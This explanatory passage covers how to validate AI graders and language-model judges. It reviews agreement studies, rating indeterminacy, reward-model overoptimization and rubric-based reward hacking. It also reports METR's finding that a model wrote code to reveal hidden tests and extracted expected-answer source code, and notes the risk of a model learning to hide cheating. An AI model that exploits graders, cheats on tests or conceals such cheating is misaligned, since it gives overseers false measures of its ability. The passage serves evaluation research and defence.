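Some of the experts could probably guess which system had produced a piece of work, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. If experts favoured or disliked particular systems, a grader trained to imitate them could learn the same preferences, which would raise its agreement with them.

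### Judges of medical text

In 13 of the healthcare studies that Li and colleagues examined, judges agreed with experts on between 66% and 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. Ten studies reported kappas from 0.59 to 0.88, and 13 reported correlations from 0.40 to 0.94.

Judges generally agreed with experts more often on narrow tasks. One judge checked statements in hospital summaries and agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements, while agreement on counselling replies in another study was 73%. The lowest agreement, 66%, was on a task with four possible labels for how well two medical terms matched. Chance agreement is usually lower with four labels than with two, so that judge may not have been the weakest.

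A typical judge may not do as well as these, because researchers whose judges performed badly may have been less likely to publish the comparison. Performance can also fall when the cases change. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its agreement with human raters fell from a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary concepts to 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered. A different mix of labels could explain some of that drop, but anyone relying on this judge to catch errors would need to test it on cases that contain errors.

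In one study, the same judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The figures are compatible because the more experts disagree, the easier it is to match one of them. If three experts answer yes or no and are unanimous on 60% of cases, any answer matches at least one of them on the other 40%. A coin flip would then agree with at least one expert on 70% of all cases and with the majority on 50%. Measuring agreement with at least one expert can therefore make a poor judge look good where the task is hardest.

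To test judges on a task with serious consequences, Reese and colleagues turned published case descriptions of people with delusions or hallucinations into 16 messages to a chatbot and collected replies from four language models. They worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no criteria, including whether the reply validated the delusion and whether it failed to suggest professional help. Two people rated all 64 replies on each criterion, agreed with an overall kappa of 0.80, and then settled their disagreements to produce a consensus label for each decision.

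The team ran three judges 25 times each and compared them with the consensus:

| Judge | Overall kappa with the consensus |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.74 |

Kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, which is usually obvious from the text. The majority vote had its lowest kappa, 0.34, on whether the reply encouraged or expanded on the delusion. A developer who saw only the overall kappa of 0.74 might overestimate how well the judges detect this, one of the main dangers the study was designed to find.

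An overall kappa can be high even when a judge ignores the replies. Suppose raters answer yes to one criterion for 90% of replies and to another for 10%. A judge that always answers yes to the first and no to the second would agree with them 90% of the time, with an overall kappa of 0.80, but its kappa on each criterion separately would be 0. Validations of a judge with several criteria should therefore report each criterion separately, as Reese and colleagues did.

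The majority vote did no better than Gemini alone, which isn't surprising because the other two judges were much weaker. Even if three judges were right on 90%, 80% and 70% of cases and their mistakes were unrelated, their majority vote would be right on only 90.2%. If they shared mistakes, the vote would probably be less accurate than the best judge. In Li and colleagues' review, some of the highest agreement rates came from groups of judges, but those groups worked on different tasks from the single judges, so the task may explain the difference.

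The two human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that trained raters might give more valid labels. All the messages came from people with symptoms of psychosis, so the study can't show how the judges would assess replies to other users. Challenging a false belief counts as a fault under these criteria, but it would often be the right response to someone who is simply mistaken.

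Clearer questions may help people agree. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers wrote a specific yes-or-no question for each message and used GPT-4o as the judge. The two people who checked its verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.96. The messages were different, so the questions may not account for all of the high agreement. Still, it is easier to agree on whether a reply listed tall bridges than on whether it "embellished" a delusion.

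### When more than one rating is reasonable

*Rating indeterminacy* occurs when a rater can see good reasons for two different ratings. For example, a comment may be toxic if it is sincere and harmless if it is a joke, and the instructions may not cover jokes. Under *forced choice*, raters have to pick one rating, so the developer can't tell a confident "no" from a "no" that was nearly a "yes". Developers can instead ask each rater for a *response set*, which contains every rating the rater considers reasonable.

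Suppose a developer has 100 comments and wants to choose between two judges. For 30 comments either answer is reasonable, and human raters who have to choose one say these comments aren't toxic:

| Type of comment | Number | Raters' forced choice | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clearly toxic** | 30 | Toxic | Toxic | 20 toxic, 10 not |
| **Clearly harmless** | 40 | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
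| **Either is reasonable** | 30 | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
| **Agreement with forced choice** | | | 70% | 90% |
| **Share of reasonable ratings** | | | 100% | 90% |

Under forced choice, the developer would select judge B, which misses a third of the clearly toxic comments. Judge A gives no unreasonable ratings, but it loses 30 points because it resolves doubtful cases differently from the raters.

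Which judge is better depends on what a website wants to hide. If it wants to hide any comment that a reader could reasonably call toxic, judge A hides all 60 of them and judge B only 20. If it wants to hide only the clearly toxic ones, judge A hides 30 too many and judge B misses 10. Response sets let the developer see this choice. If the judge also gives a response set, the website can apply either policy to the judge's ratings, or change policy later without asking anyone to rate the comments again.

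*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, the earlier version of this work by Guerdan and colleagues, separates three reasons why human ratings vary: raters may interpret the task differently, make careless mistakes, or find several ratings reasonable and have to pick one. Forced-choice data doesn't distinguish between these reasons. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option can solve the last problem, provided that raters use it only when they consider both answers reasonable. If some also use it when they are tired or don't want to make the effort to decide, it adds a new source of error.

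Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks in the published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets, in which raters select every rating they consider reasonable. This was the largest loss they found, so a developer can't use it to predict the loss on an ordinary task. Response sets take raters more effort and make little difference when nearly every case has one reasonable rating. A developer could collect them on a small sample first to see how often raters select more than one rating.

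Raters can also disagree because each finds a different rating reasonable. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a mock Thai bar examination. Three qualified examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers. Every rater had the question, the official answer and the grading rules, and could award up to 10 points.

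On 12 of the answers, the examiners agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73. The other three answers reached the correct conclusion about a company director's authority but didn't cite the exception in the law that justified it. The grading rules allow 0 or 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 points for one with good reasoning. They don't specify where an answer with this omission belongs. The table gives the examiners' scores and those of the three models that the team studied most closely:

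| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

These three answers reduced the examiners' alpha for the full set to 0.36, while the three models had an alpha of 0.77. Of all 26 models, 22 gave average scores close to those of examiners B and C, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came close to examiner A. The other three fell in between. The models' high agreement with one another therefore mostly reflects a shared preference on a question that the rules leave open, and doesn't make them better examiners.

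The team counted a model as siding with the majority if its average score was at least 5. B and C scored these answers between 6 and 8, so "sided" is slightly too strong for the 22 models that met the threshold. On the first answer, examiner A rated the reasoning unusable, B and C rated it good, and the three models in the table rated it acceptable. The models were much closer to B and C, but their rating was an intermediate one that no examiner had given that answer.

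With only three examiners and three disputed answers, we also can't tell which reading is more common among Thai examiners. If the study had included two examiners like A, the same models would have matched the minority. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that developers who choose a judge by its agreement with a panel tend to select the majority's reading. A student who omitted the exception could then lose about six points with examiner A but score well with almost any judge.

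Response sets might not resolve this dispute, because examiner A may not consider a 7 reasonable. The people responsible for the examination could decide how many points to deduct for the omission and add that to the rules. If they want to keep both readings, they could report how often an answer's score depends on which reading is used, or have examiners from both sides grade the disputed answers.

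### Grading questions the judge can't answer

Eight of the models that graded the Thai essays had also taken the examination, and the examiners who marked their answers didn't know that any candidate was a language model. The models scored between 8 and 20 out of 30, and five scored below the usual pass mark of 15. Models with low examination scores weren't poor judges by the study's measure, which was how closely they followed examiners B and C. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest examination score but followed those two examiners most closely.

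Eight models are too few to establish that weak candidates make better judges, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory. A judge that agrees with B and C may also still grade incorrectly, particularly on the disputed answers. But the result suggests that a model given the official answer can grade in line with experts, even on questions that it answers badly.

A reference answer makes such a difference because it changes the task. Without one, the judge has to know the answer or recognise a mistake in somebody else's. With one, it can compare two texts. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and the system it grades gets half of all the questions right, whether or not the judge knows them. The judge passes any answer that matches its own. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time:

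| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge knows the answer** | 30 passed | 30 failed |
| **Judge doesn't know the answer** | 20 failed | 10 passed, 10 failed |

The judge gives the correct verdict on 70 of 100 answers. Although 50 of the answers are right, it passes only 40, and 10 of those are wrong. A correct reference answer could remove nearly all of these errors, because the judge would only have to check whether two answers mean the same thing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same kind of mistake in real models when it used the judge's own answers as the answer key.

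Medical studies show that judges can misgrade more complex work when they lack knowledge. Li and colleagues describe judges that graded how well AI systems assigned diagnosis codes to patients. The judges confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled past conditions, which made the systems look more accurate than they were. In another study, a judge based on GPT-4o altered the matching problems it was meant to grade and then solved the altered versions. Fluent explanations can make such mistakes hard to notice, particularly for a developer who isn't a doctor.

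Reference answers can be wrong too, as Epoch AI found with its mathematics problems. A judge that follows a wrong reference will fail correct answers and pass any that repeat the error. Developers can test for this by giving the judge some wrong references. If it accepts all of them, its verdicts are only as reliable as the references. That may be acceptable when experts have checked every reference, but it is risky when another language model wrote them.

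Open-ended tasks often have several good answers, and a judge may mark down a sound argument because it differs from the reference. Supplying several references or listing the points that any good answer must contain can help, but the developer still has to specify how serious each omission is. In the Thai study, all three closely studied models named the missing exception in their explanations for every disputed answer. The official answer had helped them find the omission, but it didn't specify how many points to deduct.

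## Keeping a grader valid when systems are optimised against it

The glaucoma grader had no effect on the eyes it graded. If it mistook a harmless reflection for healthy tissue, such reflections didn't become more common, so the error rate its developers had measured still applied. AI systems, however, can change in response to a grader. Developers use graders' scores to train systems and to choose which answers to keep, and both practices favour answers that the grader overrates. Using a grader in these ways can therefore make it less accurate.

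### Choosing the best of many answers

In *best-of-n sampling*, a system writes n answers to the same question and a grader picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the answers' true quality and the grader's errors are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top-scoring answer out of 100 will score about 3.5 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.8 points above average. The rest of its lead is grader error, because an answer is more likely to come top if the grader has overrated it.

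The chosen answer is still better than average here, and a larger n would improve it further. With a different kind of error, quality can fall. Suppose quality averages 5 out of 10, again with a standard deviation of 1, and the grader scores 99% of answers perfectly. The other 1% contain a phrase that makes the grader award 10, although their true quality is 3:

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer has the phrase | Its average score | Its average true quality |
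|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 10.0 | 3.0 |

If experts checked the grader on 100 random answers, there would be a 37% chance that none contained the phrase. If they checked 100 answers that the grader had picked from sets of 100, about 63 would contain it.

*Reinforcement learning* applies the same pressure during training. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with high scores. If the phrase earns 10 points, the model will use it more often.

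### An early measurement

Tracking true quality during training would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. This gold model labelled the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked the scores the gold model gave its answers.

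The gold score first rose and then fell, both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised system had moved from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if both systems give every possible answer the same probability, and for best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gain in gold score was approximately

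best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the grader's faults reduce it. With best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model might keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length had stopped improving them. Random errors like those in the first example can't explain the fall.

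Larger reward models and more labels improved the results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising the system for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping early. The formula implies that developers could reduce the loss by periodically collecting new labels and retraining the reward model, but the team didn't test this.

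The experiment used a model as its gold standard, so it leaves out answers that people themselves overrate. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate a grader, which the models of 2022 could not do.

### Training on rubrics

More recent experiments use language-model judges with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. A judge decided which rubric criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted total of those criteria. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies also assessed the answers, but its verdicts were not used in training.

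Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge on 92% of both. During training, the team looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and calculated what share all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
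| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise under GPT-4o-mini is good evidence that the model was learning to exploit the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the strong judge reduced exploitation without ending it, but the steady rates under that judge are harder to interpret. A judge that makes random mistakes will also credit some criteria wrongly at every check, even if the model has learned nothing about the judge's weaknesses.

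On HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak judge's scores kept rising, so they didn't reveal the decline. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer left unstated, and in 29% it accepted related material in place of the specific claim. Splitting criteria that have several requirements might prevent some of the first group.

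A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

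About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. These changes fit the incentive well, though the team didn't rewrite the rubrics to test whether the incentive caused them.

The panel members were all models, so they may share mistakes. A preference for long answers can't explain this result, because that preference would have helped the trained model. Still, a blind comparison by doctors would be more convincing. The team could afford only one training run per setting.

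### Planting a bias in the judge

A real judge has several biases, so it is hard to tell when a model starts to exploit one of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a single known bias in each run. They added 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, which was particular words, a blessing, a set format or self-praise. This was a large bonus, since they counted an ordinary score above 0.5 as success.

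They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on either health questions or instruction-following tasks. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations, starting between step 68 and step 478. On each kind of task, exploitation began sooner for features that were more common in successful answers early in training. One likely reason is that rewarding good answers also reinforces whatever features they happen to contain.

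The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training with the unaltered judge, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a language-model judge, didn't show a similar drop. On that benchmark, a model trained on instruction-following with the bonus scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the one trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favoured the same features. Checking one language model with another can therefore miss the fault that training has exploited.

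### Remedies during training

The strongest evidence is for using a better judge, which kept the false-credit rate from rising in Mahmoud's experiments. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a cheaper remedy that leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. The method improved scores by up to 3% on HealthBench-Hard and 7% on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, as measured by a stronger judge that wasn't used in training. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. The gains are modest, and the method can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks.

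*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair rubrics before training. The method simulates how a model might exploit a rubric, then revises the rubric to detect the faults in the resulting answers. This could help with missing criteria, but only for exploits that the simulation produces.

Developers can also stop training before exploitation does much damage. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without it. Under the weak judge, this measure stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's rubric scores. In all four main runs, the two peaks were within 100 training steps of each other. The measure needs no outside judge, but it can't detect a bad rubric because it tracks how well the model has absorbed whatever rubric it is given.

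### Measuring a judge's biases

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) lists three well-known biases in judges that compare two answers. These judges may favour an answer because of its position, because of its length, or because a model from their own family wrote it. The best way to measure a bias is to change only the feature in question.

Developers who already run each pair in both orders can use the results to measure position bias. Suppose a judge picks the same answer both times for 140 of 200 pairs, whichever answer comes first for 50, and whichever comes second for 10. Random inconsistency would split the 60 inconsistent pairs about evenly, so the judge favours whichever answer comes first. Averaging the two orders cancels this preference in the overall results.

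To check whether a grader rewards length, the developer can pad an answer with repetition and see whether its score rises. Counting how often the grader chooses the longer answer isn't enough, because longer answers may be better. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, point out that a program that scores essays only by length can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with one another. Such a program would pass many comparisons with an expert panel, but students could raise their scores just by writing more.

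Family preference is harder to isolate, because nobody can change which model wrote an answer while keeping the text the same. Changing the name attached to an answer tests whether the name affects the judge's choice, but the writing style may affect it too. A developer can compare the judge with people and with judges from other families on the same pairs. If the judge picks its own family's answers 60% of the time and people pick them 50% of the time, the gap suggests a bias, but if people also pick them 60% of the time, the answers are probably better.

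*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* generalises this comparison. It groups pairs by a feature, such as which answer is longer, and compares the judge's confidence with how often people chose that answer. It does this separately at each confidence level, so that overconfidence at one level doesn't cancel out underconfidence at another. It then uses human-labelled pairs to adjust the judge's confidence. On five datasets, this reduced errors for named and unnamed groups and improved predictions of people's choices.

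The method can correct biases that nobody has named if its numerical summary of the text captures the pattern of errors. Naming a bias gives a stronger guarantee, but even that guarantee covers only answers like those that people labelled. If a developer trains a system against the corrected judge, the system may start writing answers that the correction doesn't cover.

### Writers who tried to fool an essay scorer

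People can also adapt to a grader. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to trick e-rater, the essay-scoring program of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), into giving scores that were too high or too low. The 27 writers, who included students, linguistics professors and testing specialists, read how the program worked and then wrote 63 essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools.

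Writers tried to trick e-rater into scoring essays higher or lower than human readers did. It gave higher scores than the readers to 26 of the 30 essays the writers predicted it would overrate, and in eight cases the difference was at least two points on a six-point scale. It gave lower scores to only 10 of the 24 essays they predicted it would underrate. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times.

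On essays written to fool e-rater, the two human readers' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other but at only 0.42 and 0.37 with e-rater's. *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) reports correlations of 0.76 to 0.80 between a human rater and a later version of the program on ordinary GRE essays. Improvements to the program may explain some of the difference, but the attempts to fool it probably explain much of it.

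According to Powers and colleagues (2014), later versions of e-rater flag essays with such repetition and send them to human raters. ETS also limited what anyone could gain by fooling the program. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, tested e-rater on more than 750,000 essay responses, and its overall agreement with human raters met the essay-scoring rules. But on one type of essay, it scored test-takers from China as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did, six times the permitted difference for a subgroup. Those test-takers may have prepared in ways that suited the program, or it may have overrated some other feature of their writing.

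ETS therefore decided to use e-rater only as a check on a human rater. If the two scores are within half a point, the human score stands. Otherwise a second person reads the essay, and the result is the average of the two human scores. An essay gains nothing from an inflated e-rater score, because that score is never included in the result. However, 41% to 47% of essays were expected to need more than one human rating. A developer could use a language-model judge in the same way for decisions that justify the expense.

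### When the treatment of cheating decides the score

Tests can be exploited too, even when they accept every correct solution and reject every honest but incorrect one. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer.

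METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both are based on the same attempts by the model. Counting cheating as failure makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting them as successes measures something closer to the model's ability to get past the tests. Any cheating that METR missed would count as success under all three rules.

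METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Anyone reporting such a score should therefore publish the rule for cheating, the number of attempts it affected and the result under other reasonable rules. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

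Training a model to avoid detected cheating could make later measurements worse if the model only learns to hide the cheating. METR raises a similar concern about training against a model's written reasoning, and approves of OpenAI's decision not to do so. Monitoring that reasoning is more informative if the model has never been rewarded for making it look innocent.

### A maintenance routine

Developers should set aside some expert labels and never use them to train the system or its grader. They should also avoid repeatedly using these labels to choose between graders, because that is another form of best-of-n selection. Suppose 20 graders each agree with experts 85% of the time in general, and their mistakes are unrelated. On the same 200 labelled cases, the best-scoring grader would appear to agree about 90% of the time. Developers can use one set of labels to choose a grader and another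 for the final check.

For each new system, and after each substantial round of training, experts should rate a new random sample of outputs without seeing the grader's scores. Earlier validation results may not apply to the new outputs. In Kumar's study, for example, the judge agreed less well on machine-written reports than on those from aid agencies. Developers should also have experts rate some of the highest-scoring outputs, where exploitation is easiest to find, but keep these separate from the random sample when estimating overall error rates. When a system is trained on rubrics, experts should also compare its answers with the old system's without using the rubric.

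The direction of disagreement between a grader and experts can change much more than the total. Suppose both judge 200 outputs from a system before it is trained against the grader, and 200 after. Before training, the grader passes 10 outputs that experts fail and fails 10 that experts pass. After training, it passes 22 that experts fail and fails 4 that experts pass. Total disagreement has risen only from 10% to 13%, but the grader's pass rate is now 9 percentage points higher than the experts' (95% confidence interval 4 to 14). Developers should plot the difference in pass rates over time alongside the grader's scores and look for groups of outputs in which it is larger.

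The grader has to stay the same during a comparison. For a language-model judge, this means recording and fixing the model version, prompt, rubric and settings. If developers repair a fault that a system has exploited, they should treat the repaired grader as a new version. They can then check it against expert labels and rescore the old systems with it, so that a change in the grader isn't mistaken for a change in the systems.

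Developers should decide in advance what result would make them stop using the grader. For example, they could withdraw it if the lower end of the confidence interval for how much it overstates the pass rate is above 3 points, or if experts prefer the old system in a blind comparison while the grader scores the new one higher. The sample has to be large enough to detect the problem. If the grader and experts disagree on 10% of 200 outputs, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the interval could include zero even if the grader overstated the pass rate by 3 points. After withdrawing a grader, developers should go back to expert ratings until a repaired version passes on new cases.
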